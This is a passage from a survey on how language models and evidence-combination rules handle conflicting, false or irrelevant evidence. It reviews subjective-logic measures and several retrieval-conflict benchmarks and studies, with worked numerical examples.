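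Dempster's rule fails more seriously in a famous example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the tumour at 0.0001 and assigns the other 0.9999 to "undecided".

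Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the fault lies in the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a share of exactly zero, which rules it out as impossible. If both are right to do so, only the tumour remains. If each doctor instead puts 0.98 on the main diagnosis, 0.01 on the tumour and 0.01 on "undecided", the rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and only 0.015 to the tumour. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but in practice a rule so sensitive to a change of 0.01 needs more careful inputs than most sources can provide.

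Under Yager's rule, the result for three sources can depend on the order in which they are combined. Suppose a third passage also puts 0.9 on date A. Combining it with the result for the first two passages gives date A a belief of 0.83. If the two passages favouring date A are combined first and the one favouring date B is added last, date A gets only 0.10. Combining all three at once removes the dependence on order but also gives 0.10, so the rule still treats a two-to-one majority of confident passages as almost total ignorance.

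The transferable belief model, which Guo and colleagues also reviewed, can keep conflict separate from ignorance. Because it allows for the right answer being missing from the list, the 0.81 can be left unassigned to any listed answer, as a warning that something is wrong with the list or the sources. Ignorance stays at 0.01. This comes closest to recording the two states as they are, but anyone making a decision must first convert the beliefs into ordinary probabilities. Guo and colleagues also cite Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's argument that no single combination rule suits every situation.

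### Whether more evidence reduces dissonance

Guo and colleagues class both vacuity and dissonance as epistemic because more evidence can reduce them. More evidence reduces vacuity because K stays the same in the formula while S grows, but its effect on dissonance depends on what the new evidence supports.

Zhao, one of Guo's co-authors, proved a result that counts against the general claim. If evidence for every answer grows equally and without limit, dissonance approaches 1, while vacuity and the epistemic part of the entropy approach 0. For the mixed review, increasing the parameters from (50, 50) to (500, 500) raises dissonance from 0.98 to 0.998. Halving the dissonance at (50, 50) would take 100 new pieces of evidence for one answer and none for the other.

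Dissonance can rise even as more evidence makes the answer clearer. Suppose that 70% of web pages give the right date for an event and 30% give the same wrong one. Ten pages, split seven to three, have a dissonance of 0.5. A hundred pages, split 70 to 30, have a dissonance of 0.59, and the figure approaches 0.6 as the number of pages grows. A reader who starts out undecided between the two dates, and knows that each page is independently right 70% of the time, would be about 97% sure of the right date after ten pages and practically certain after a hundred.

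This happens because the counts work like draws from one of Keynes's urns. They give an estimate of the proportion of sources that support each date, and the true proportion is 70 to 30. Judging whether the majority is right also requires an assumption about how reliable the sources are.

Dissonance about a date falls if someone finds much better evidence. If 49 pages support each date and Nixon's service record counts for as much as 900 pages, consulting it reduces the dissonance from 0.98 to about 0.1. Discarding evidence can reduce it further. If 48 of the 49 pages for one date turn out to be copies of the remaining page, removing them leaves counts of 49 and 1 and lowers the dissonance to 0.04, while the vacuity rises only from 0.02 to 0.04. Guo and colleagues' claim is therefore reasonable for disputed facts, provided that "more evidence" includes evidence about which sources to trust.

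Dissonance is a much less convincing measure for disputes over values, such as how much farming and wetland the Guadiana basin should have. More good reasons on both sides would push the dissonance towards 1. If a hundred more farmers explained why they need the water, the dissonance would fall, even though the conservationists' reasons would be as strong as before.

### What the formulas assume

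Subjective logic requires a fixed list of possible answers, and the length of the list affects the result more than it should. With two possible dates and one website supporting each, vacuity and dissonance are both 0.5. If the list contains all 365 days of the year, the same two websites give a vacuity of 0.995 and a dissonance of 0.005, so an obvious conflict looks like nearly pure ignorance. This happens because the calculation starts by adding 1 for every answer on the list, even if no evidence supports it.

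Guo and colleagues say that step is taken without loss of generality, but their survey also describes an alternative that works better here. The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model adds a fixed total of at most 2, however long the list is. If subjective logic also added a total of 2, the vacuity and the dissonance would both be 0.5 for either list.

High dissonance is a sign of conflict only if the answers also exclude each other and all the evidence concerns the same event. The pages about the 5 kg and 9 kg watermelons would produce dissonance if a program treated them as answers to the same question. A coin that has landed heads 49 times and tails 49 times has a dissonance of 0.98 too, even though no toss contradicts another.

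Some evidence rules out an answer without choosing among the rest. Li and colleagues discuss blurry photographs that show either a husky or a wolf, and call the resulting uncertainty vagueness. In a variant of their example with counts of 3, 12 and 12, all 24 pieces of evidence for the two stronger answers support only "one of these two". The probabilities and the vacuity stay the same, but the dissonance falls from 0.744 to 0.2 and the vagueness rises from 0 to 0.8. This state is not clearly either ignorance or conflict, because there is plenty of evidence, but none of it favours one of the two leading answers over the other, and little of it is contradictory.

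Finally, the evidence has to be countable and independent. Coloured balls are easy to count, but it is unclear how many web pages equal one service record, or how many witnesses equal the sound recording in the Kennedy case. Li and colleagues explain that in a neural network, the count is a weighted number of supporting training examples, and the network learns the weights. They also cite the criticism by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that training data contains no true values against which to check such estimates.

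Copying breaks the assumption of independence. If 49 websites took Nixon's date from history.com and 49 others took a different one from Wikipedia, counting pages would give a vacuity of 0.02 and a dissonance of 0.98. Counting the two original sources gives 0.5 for both measures, so looking for another independent source is still worthwhile.

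## Evidence that is contradictory, false or irrelevant

Two passages in a prompt can support incompatible answers for three reasons. In a true disagreement, such as the two published dates for Nixon's retirement, both sources are credible and address the same question, and no available evidence shows which is wrong. With false evidence, one source is right and the other is mistaken or made up, and someone who checked could tell which. With irrelevant evidence, both sources may be accurate, but one is about something else.

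*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for Michael Jordan's year of birth. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor with the same name, and a third gives a fabricated year, 1998. If the user means the basketball player, the 1998 page is false evidence and the 1956 page is irrelevant.

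If the evidence is false or irrelevant, a reader can resolve the conflict by discarding the bad page. In a true disagreement, such as the one over Nixon's dates, discarding one date would only hide that a credible source gives it. But if Nixon's service record showed which date is wrong, the disagreement would become a case of false evidence. Whether a conflict counts as true disagreement or false evidence therefore depends on what the reader can check.

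Some recent tests separate these kinds of evidence. *NOVA* (2026) sorts passages by whether they support the right answer, support a wrong one, are on topic but don't contain the answer, or are unrelated. *FutureBench* (2026) pairs each question with a true, a false and an uninformative passage of similar length and style, so that a model can't recognise the false one by its appearance.

### How often a search returns different answers

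In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often an ordinary web search returns conflicting answers. They retrieved up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions labelled unambiguous in an earlier dataset. Human annotators recorded which answer each result supported, judging each one separately. About 25% of the questions had results that supported different answers, and these questions had 2.47 answers on average. The share was about 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how".

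The figure is an estimate because only one annotator judged each question. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, and the two sets of judgements about conflict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Different answers also don't always contradict each other. Google's results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included 17 June 2003 and 2 July 2011, perhaps because the pages used different definitions of an album.

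The share is probably higher among all the questions people ask, because the study left out ambiguous ones. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites an earlier finding that more than half of the natural questions in one dataset are ambiguous.

Phi-3 and Claude 3 Sonnet were less accurate on questions with conflicting pages. Phi-3 gave exactly the reference answer to 52% of the questions without conflict and 43% of those with it, while Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. But questions that produce conflicting pages may simply be harder. When Liu and colleagues planted wrong answers in half of the search results for a different set of questions, Phi-3's accuracy fell only from 30% to 26%.

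The annotators most often resolved conflicts by choosing the most common answer. But at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. Restricting the results to trusted websites didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's performance.

### Noticing a disagreement and reporting it

Wikipedia's editors put warning tags on articles that contradict themselves or each other. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used these tags to write *WikiContradict*, a set of 253 test items, each with a question and two passages that answer it differently. In one item, the passages disagree on whether two or three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. In 36% of the items, the contradiction takes some reasoning to find. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* sinking, but the other only implies a number by reporting 1,195 deaths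 among 1,959 people.

The researchers graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. When a model received only one of the passages, it gave that passage's answer 83% to 98% of the time. When it received both, a correct response had to give both answers and make clear that they conflict, without preferring either. The models did this only 2% to 10% of the time. They usually gave one answer, or gave both and argued for one of them. Telling the models to take account of contradictions raised Llama 3 70B's rate of correct responses from 10% to 44%, mostly on the obvious contradictions, but GPT-4's only from 6% to 10%.

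When asked to look for contradictions, the models could often find them, with GPT-4 identifying about 88%. But after the researchers edited each pair of passages to agree, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and reported nonexistent conflicts in the rest. On an equal mix of conflicting and consistent pairs, it would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

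Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms, but they still often fail to act on contradictions they can detect. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax problems containing contradictory facts. The four most accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked to check the problems, but declined to answer at most 15% of the time when asked to solve them. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 5.5% of the consistent problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none. The tasks are too different from the Wikipedia questions to measure progress since 2024, but a separate checking step helps.

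The checkers sometimes mistook contradictions for missing information. Across all the models, they labelled 77% of the contradictory problems as contradictory, 16% as missing information and 7% as having nothing wrong with them.

Language models still miss many contradictions that take reasoning to find. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to screen documents before adding them to a collection. On the WikiContradict passages, the model detected 75% of the explicit contradictions but only 54% of those that required reasoning. A preliminary filter that sent the model only pairs of similar passages would have reduced overall detection from 67% to about 60%.

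### Which side a model takes

*Don't Pick a Winner* reports that when two documents disagree, the model reading them usually picks one without telling the user. A system built to show both sources when it couldn't choose between them stated the conflict in 39% of cases with a Qwen model and 31% with a Llama model.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, asked models to explain their reasoning before answering from two conflicting passages. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured one passage without giving a reason 24% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38%. Models were much more likely to settle the conflict from memory if they already had an answer to the question.

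Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, measured this preference for familiar answers on a large scale. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama 3 70B write passages supporting either the fact or an altered version of it. The altered versions were plain misinformation, claims set in the future, or claims about someone else with the same name. The collection has about 7.45 million claims with supporting passages and 553,117 multiple-choice questions.

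The experiment used only questions that a model already answered correctly. Each model received one passage supporting the familiar answer and one supporting an altered answer. When the 12 models chose either answer, they chose the familiar one about 60% to 77% of the time. The preference was weaker in larger models, falling from 77% in the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 60% in the largest. Relying on memory helped here because the familiar answer was always correct, but it would hurt if the fact had changed since training.

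Not all of these passages conflict. In one example, asked which award Anne Hathaway received, one passage says an Emmy and another a Hugo Award, but a person can win both. In another version, the Hugo winner is a different Anne Hathaway, so that passage is irrelevant to a question about the actress.

Memory helps less with contentious questions. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a web page make a model more likely to adopt the page's answer. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with paragraphs from real websites arguing each side. They showed a model one paragraph for each side, in both orders, and required it to answer "yes" or "no" from the text alone. A paragraph's win rate was how often the model gave the answer that paragraph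 supported.

Paragraphs whose content was closer to the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. In a follow-up experiment, adding a sentence saying the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered it. This is worrying because anyone can easily add such a sentence to a page without making it more reliable.

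Because the models had to answer yes or no, they could not express doubt or point out that both paragraphs might be right. For the question of whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one source reported risks from erythritol and another said that xylitol, a different sweetener, was safe. Newer models can still be one-sided when they are free to write a full answer. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the claims in three models' answers to such questions were supported by some of the supplied documents and contradicted by others.

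The number of documents on each side also affects models' answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) started with one document for each side and then added more. Repeated and paraphrased documents changed the answers less than distinct ones did. The smaller effect is partly reassuring, but ideally copies would have no effect, since they are not independent evidence.

### Whether uncertainty rises with conflict

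Most of these experiments recorded which answer a model gave but not its confidence in that answer. A model that gives one of the conflicting answers could still assign it a lower probability than it would if the sources agreed.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested how conflicting documents affect models' certainty on biomedical questions. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one made every model less certain on average, especially when the incorrect document came first. But adding a correct document before an incorrect one made four models more certain, even though the documents now disagreed. The paper concludes that uncertainty often depends on which document dominates, not on the contradiction itself.

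The models' memories may explain part of this result. If a model has already learned the correct answer, an incorrect document on its own conflicts with what it learned, and adding a correct document gives the model a reason to be more certain. If so, the change in certainty is reasonable, but low uncertainty is still a poor sign that the documents agree.

Conflict raised uncertainty slightly in another experiment. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-4B to work out a rule from examples, some of which were wrong. The wrong examples raised its average entropy per token from about 0.14 to 0.17 bits. This average covers all the tokens in the model's reasoning, so the increase may be larger at the steps where the examples disagree.

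Models can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Cheng and colleagues found that they did this more often as the conflict between passages became stronger. Models therefore respond to conflict to some extent, but a confident answer doesn't show that the sources agree.

### People who share a name

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) created apparent conflicts without any false statements. Their dataset, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name. For example, a question about George Washington's occupation comes with passages about the US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Each question has two to eight different answers, and a model must give every answer the passages support.

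The 11 models were 92% to 98% accurate when they saw one passage at a time. When they saw all the passages together, their accuracy ranged from 10% for a Qwen1.5 model to 84% for Llama 3 70B. Telling the models about the conflict and showing them examples improved most models' accuracy, and raised the Qwen model's to 52%.

Pham and colleagues report that models generally do better on questions with many conflicting answers than on those with few, and conclude that models are less sensitive to subtle conflicts. A second name among the passages might look like stray text, but five or six names make it obvious that the question has several answers. Once a model detects the conflict, the main difficulty is listing every answer, so questions with more answers should be harder.

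Their results support this only weakly. The table compares questions with up to four answers to questions with more. The averages weight each model equally, and one model couldn't be included in the second test.

| | Not told of the conflict | Told of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Models more accurate with few answers | 4 | 7 |
| Models more accurate with many answers | 6 | 3 |
| Models equally accurate | 1 | 0 |
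| Average accuracy with few answers | 42.0% | 61.1% |
| Average accuracy with many answers | 40.7% | 59.0% |

When not told of the conflict, six models did better on questions with many answers, but four of those six belong to the Qwen1.5 family. Across all models, average performance was slightly better on questions with few answers. The explanation may be right for some models, but the pattern does not hold for models in general.

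The models also failed in different ways. For each model, the researchers reviewed up to 100 responses that contained none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 gave no answer in 99% of these, often explaining that several people shared the name and asking which one the user meant. Gemma, a small model, gave no answer in 92%, but it said that it didn't have enough information, when in fact the information conflicted. The largest Qwen model gave no answer in only 8% and often chose one person without mentioning the others, which could mislead a user who doesn't know that they exist.

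### Debate between documents

A system should handle different kinds of conflict differently. If the user might mean either Michael Jordan, it should keep both birth years but reject a fabricated one. Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test both abilities at once. It has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. About 3.8 of the documents support a valid answer, and the rest are false or irrelevant. A response is correct only if it includes all the valid answers and none of the false ones.

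The researchers also proposed a method in which several copies of a model debate the documents.

1. Each copy reads one document and answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with an explanation.
3. The first copies read the summary and may defend or change their answers.
4. The process repeats until none of them changes its answer, or for at most three rounds.

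Giving each document its own reader prevents several documents that agree from outweighing one with a different valid answer. The table compares debate with putting all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval contains altered facts but only one right answer per question, and AmbigDocs contains shared names but no deliberate falsehoods.

| Model | FaithEval: one prompt → debate | AmbigDocs: one prompt → debate | RAMDocs: one prompt → debate |
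|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

Debate improved every score, but by much less when the documents combined shared names, falsehoods and irrelevant text. Debate adds no new evidence, so the copies of the model can expose a false document only by comparing it with the other documents or with what the model remembers. Performance also fell as more documents supported the same false answer. With 5.5 documents and three rounds, the method needs up to about 20 model responses per question, which is a lot of computation for Llama's gain of 1.8 points on RAMDocs.

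Alternatively, models can be trained on conflicts. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions from ConflictBank, with extra practice on whichever type of conflict was contributing less to the training. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82.8 on ConflictBank and 58.7 on RAMDocs, compared with 76.6 and 53.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. These scores give credit for partly correct answers, so the 58.7 doesn't mean that the small model outperformed the debates. The model wasn't trained on RAMDocs, so its lower score there may mean that the training only partly carries over to new kinds of documents, or that RAMDocs is harder.

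### Passages that do not bear on the question

An irrelevant passage can make a model less accurate, even though it adds no evidence for or against an answer and so should have no effect. The size of the drop seems to depend on the kind of passage. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B three kinds of distracting text. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the model scored 60.4 with one kind, 56.0 with another and 17.5 with the third. Prompts meant to help the model handle the distracting text made little difference with the two milder kinds.

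Misleading passages can do almost as much damage as contradictory ones. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) started with search results that contained the answer and altered one document. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the altered document contradicted the answer, and to 24.6% when it was designed to mislead in another way. Passages that negated a statement often did less harm. A passage saying that a drug does not treat a disease still contains both names, for example, and the model apparently matched words from the question and relied on its memory instead of reading the passage closely.

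Models also mistake irrelevant text for contradictory text. On pairs of texts from a fact-checking dataset, the screening model in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* wrongly reported a conflict in 11% of the pairs where one text supported the other, but in 31% of those where the evidence wasn't enough to decide. On another dataset, 19 of its 20 false alarms involved sentences that neither supported nor contradicted each other. Its stated confidence didn't help identify these mistakes, since it was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every reported conflict.

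A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether a passage is relevant. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) took questions that three models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, and compared the probabilities they gave their answers in each case. The documents clearly raised confidence in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but confidence was lower with them in four others. A system that kept only the passages that raised the model's confidence would therefore discard some useful ones, and could keep a false one that raised it.

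### One question under all three cases

Suppose a model is asked how many monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, and the possible answers are two and three. One passage says that two monks know it. The other contains the words "three monks", and the model counts it as evidence for three. With one piece of evidence for each answer, vacuity and dissonance are both 0.5.

If both passages come from Wikipedia and neither is more credible, as in the original test, this is a true disagreement. Reading the passages again won't settle it, so the model should report both numbers. The monastery might know which is right.

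Now suppose someone copied the first passage and changed "two" to "three". Once the model detects the altered copy and discards it, only one piece of evidence remains. Dissonance falls to zero, but vacuity rises to 0.67 because the answer now depends on a single source.

Finally, suppose the second passage says that three monks founded a different monastery. The passage is true but isn't about the recipe, so the model should not have counted it. Excluding it gives the same values as discarding the altered copy.

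| Case | Vacuity and dissonance at first | What the model should do | Vacuity and dissonance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True disagreement | 0.5 and 0.5 | Report both numbers and look for a better source | 0.5 and 0.5 until it finds one |
| False evidence | 0.5 and 0.5 | Discard the altered copy | 0.67 and 0 |
| Irrelevant evidence | 0.5 and 0.5 | Stop counting the passage about the other monastery | 0.67 and 0 |

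The difference between the false and irrelevant passages still matters for the next question. The altered copy is a reason to distrust other pages from the same source, whereas the passage about the other monastery may come from a reliable one.

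## Conflicts within a model's memory and between memory and text

A model can face conflicting evidence even when its prompt contains no documents, because the texts it learned from may have disagreed. For example, it has conflicting evidence about when Nixon retired if its training text gave both published dates. This differs from having nothing to recall, as when the training text never mentioned an obscure person's birthday.

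### How training leaves two answers in the weights

In the first stage of training, a model predicts each next token of a text and receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Suppose 70% of the texts about Nixon's retirement give date A and 30% give date B, and treat each date as a single token. A model that gives the dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of 2.0 bits, because its penalty is large whenever a text gives date B. Training therefore favours giving both dates probabilities close to the proportions in which they occur, whichever is right.

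No text raises the probability of any particular date for the missing birthday. The model still assigns a probability to every date, based on patterns in other people's birthdays.

Retraining the model without any page that gives date B would show the difference. The model would be left with one answer about Nixon, but removing pages could not settle the birthday. Retraining a large model to study one fact is far too expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of disagreement in public records or trained small models on invented disagreements.

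### Disputed facts in DynamicQA

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, used the edit histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata as a record of disagreement. Their dataset includes 2,500 static facts with no recorded edits and 2,495 temporal facts, which can change over time, with 2 to 23 edits each. For the 694 disputable facts, they searched Wikipedia's articles on controversial topics for words that one editor changed and another changed back. They discarded changes between near-synonyms and edits by anonymous users, which are more likely to be vandalism. Annotators then checked the questions, though they often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

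The researchers estimated semantic entropy from ten sampled answers per question. They gave each model a passage supporting a particular answer and counted the model as persuaded if it switched to that answer. They used the coherent persuasion score to measure how far the passage shifted the model's probabilities.

| Type of fact | Semantic entropy without a passage (Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen2) | Persuaded by the passage (Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen2) |
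|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.7, 11.5, 10.4 | 78%, 71%, 61% |
| Temporal | 17.4, 11.7, 11.1 | 61%, 52%, 45% |
| Disputable | 19.0, 12.4, 10.4 | 64%, 63%, 60% |

These entropies cannot be compared with the earlier figures in bits, which could not exceed 3.3 for ten samples. The formula here averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups of answers without weighting each group by its probability, so improbable answers raise the entropy a great deal.

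Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more internal conflict about facts that change or that people dispute than about static facts. Their results support this in four of six comparisons. Llama-2 and Mistral were less certain about disputable facts than static ones, but Qwen2 was not, and Llama-2 was slightly more certain about facts that change than about static ones.

The static facts are also an odd baseline. Most came from little-known Wikipedia topics, and without a passage the models answered only 9% to 13% of them correctly. Many of these questions therefore resemble the missing birthday, and the table comes close to comparing disputed facts with unknown ones. The entropies for the two differ by at most 8%, as one would expect if missing and competing information both flatten a model's distribution of answers, which the researchers point out.

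The low accuracy may also explain why, to the researchers' surprise, passages changed the models' answers about static facts most often. A passage about a birthday the model doesn't know has no stored answer to contradict, unlike a passage about Nixon. High entropy did not make a model easier to persuade. For Llama-2's answers on temporal facts, the persuasion score had a correlation of 0.003 with entropy and −0.27 with the number of edits. Retrieval may therefore work least well for the facts that most often need updating.

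### Training a model on two biographies

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created conflicts inside models directly. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of the people had two biographies that differed in one detail, either university or employer. The researchers trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and another on a clean set without the second versions. They then gave both copies unfinished sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

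A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. GPT2-XL, one of the four models tested, has 48. The logit lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In both copies of GPT2-XL, the entropy of this prediction fell at the same rate through the middle layers. The two diverged only at layer 40, where the clean copy's entropy kept falling towards 0 and the conflicted copy's rose towards 1. If those figures are in bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two universities. The other three models showed the same pattern.

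Pham and colleagues interpret this as an early commitment to one answer, followed by competition in the last few layers. The late competition is well supported, but the early commitment is less certain. Falling entropy shows that the prediction narrows, but not necessarily to one of the two universities. The logit lens is also less reliable in earlier layers, so the second answer could already be present there in a form that the lens can't detect.

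To test whether the late layers affect the answer, the researchers copied the internal activity of one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, from the clean model into the conflicted one. The most effective single layer, always among the last few, switched the answer to the clean model's in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. With real facts from DynamicQA, the best layer succeeded in only 14% to 43% of cases. Each attention layer contains many parallel units called heads, and amplifying the 30 heads that most strongly supported the other answer worked better, with success rates of 84% to 99% for the fictional people and 48% to 78% for real facts. The names in a real fact probably appeared in many other contexts during training, so fewer heads support only one of the competing answers.

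The researchers also looked for heads that handle conflict in general. Heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts switched at most 52% of answers about fictional people and 29% of answers about real facts. This fits a simpler account than a shared mechanism, though it doesn't rule one out: separate groups of heads retrieve each answer, and the stronger signal determines which one the model gives. *When Evidence Conflicts* found something similar for documents in a prompt, where certainty often depended on which document dominated. If no part of the model detects the disagreement, that would help explain why models so often give one answer without mentioning the other.

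The experiment compares conflict only with knowledge, because the clean copy had learned one university for each person. A third copy, trained on no text about Niels Cavalli, would show how entropy behaves in the last layers when the model knows nothing about him. Entropy might also stay high there, and then the late rise would not be a distinctive sign of conflict.

### When a document contradicts memory

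Early experiments suggested that models mostly ignore documents that contradict what they remember. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was partly because the documents were badly made. Earlier researchers had made them by replacing one name with another, which could produce a text saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Models usually kept their remembered answer after reading such a text, but they usually accepted the false answer when ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting it. After reading two such passages about facts from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, the eight models tested kept the remembered answer 2% to 16% of the time.

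When given one passage supporting the remembered answer and one opposing it, the models chose the remembered answer 43% to 65% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. This fits GPT-4, which had the highest rate and reached about 80% for the most popular topics, but not ChatGPT, which chose the opposing passage more often than the supporting one. Favouring memory also isn't necessarily a bias. If a model learned a fact from many reliable texts, its memory is additional evidence, and it should count for more when the fact is well known. The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama 2 7B kept the remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

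These results cover only firm memories. Before the main experiment, the researchers had each model write down what it remembered about a question, then showed it that text and asked again. On the PopQA questions, models changed their answers in 2% to 17% of cases. The researchers suggested that a model that changed its answer might have several equally plausible ones, and they removed those questions. A question about Nixon's retirement date could easily have been among them.

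### Familiarity, task and wording

The advantage of well-known facts is less general than these results suggest. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Seventeen of the models gave the remembered capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in text. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern. Models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or the frequency of a country's name may be a poor guide to how often its capital appeared in a model's training text.

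They also tested the models on the same facts without any false statement in the prompt. The smaller models could not give the author of any book in the test, so they had no memory to override when they repeated a false author from the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters completed most of the capitals and official languages correctly. The running examples need the same check, because a model that accepts a document's date for the missing birthday has no remembered date that conflicts with it, and its acceptance does not show how it treats contradictions.

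The effect of a conflict also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used the same facts in tasks that required different sources of knowledge. Contradictory passages hardly affected models that only had to copy a sentence. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was 89.2% accurate with a passage that agreed with its memory and 33.7% accurate with one that plausibly contradicted it. With an implausible contradiction, such as the claim that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, accuracy fell only to 71.8%. Memory also interfered when the researchers told the model to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 then scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than with passages that agreed with it.

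The same interference can affect models that grade other models' answers. One passage said that people can treat toothache at home and recommended motor oil. The tested model repeated this advice. Its answer matched the reference answer of "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the treatments were dangerous. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other on 50 graded answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 versus 0.90).

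Small changes in wording can have even larger effects. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the remembered capital in the question format above, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, though it lowered the share in several models from other families. The inserted paragraph is not evidence about capitals, so a change of answer can't always reflect a reassessment of the evidence.

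Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of stating the same false facts. Averaged over 16 models, the most persuasive included speaking as if to a child, giving a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and citing an authority. Saying that something "might" be true, or that "my brother believes" it, persuaded models less, which is reasonable because the speaker commits to less. But "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive wordings, and a model that then answers "yes" when asked if London is the capital may simply be answering under that supposition.

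Accepting a correction doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, identified facts that models got wrong, then supplied the correct facts for multi-step problems. On questions that chained facts from Wikidata, the share of problems that Qwen-3 1.7B solved with sound reasoning rose from 4.5% to 83.6%, but for Llama-3.2 11B it rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. On coding problems, GPT-4.1-mini barely improved.

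Feng and colleagues also sampled ten answers about each fact and found that the share of correct answers was usually close to 100% or close to zero. They infer that models are rarely uncertain. But a share near zero is ambiguous, because a model would get it whether it made ten different guesses about an unknown birthday or repeated one outdated answer ten times.

### Twelve health claims

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, examined whether a model's internal uncertainty is related to how readily it changes its position. They had four models rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four claims were clearly false, such as that vaccines cause autism. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but too absolute, such as that walking beyond 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit.

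Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own position. The researchers showed the model this statement and asked it to reconsider. They attributed the statement to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and cited one of four kinds of evidence, ranging from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200. They ran each of the 16 combinations ten times.

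Their measure, Trust Elasticity, divides the shift towards the opposing statement by the product of the source's rank and the evidence's rank, each from 1 to 4. A model that shifts two points when the Reddit user cites the pilot study scores 2/(1 × 1) = 2. The same shift when the WHO cites the large trial scores 2/(4 × 4) = 0.125. A high score therefore mostly reflects a tendency to shift in response to weak sources and evidence.

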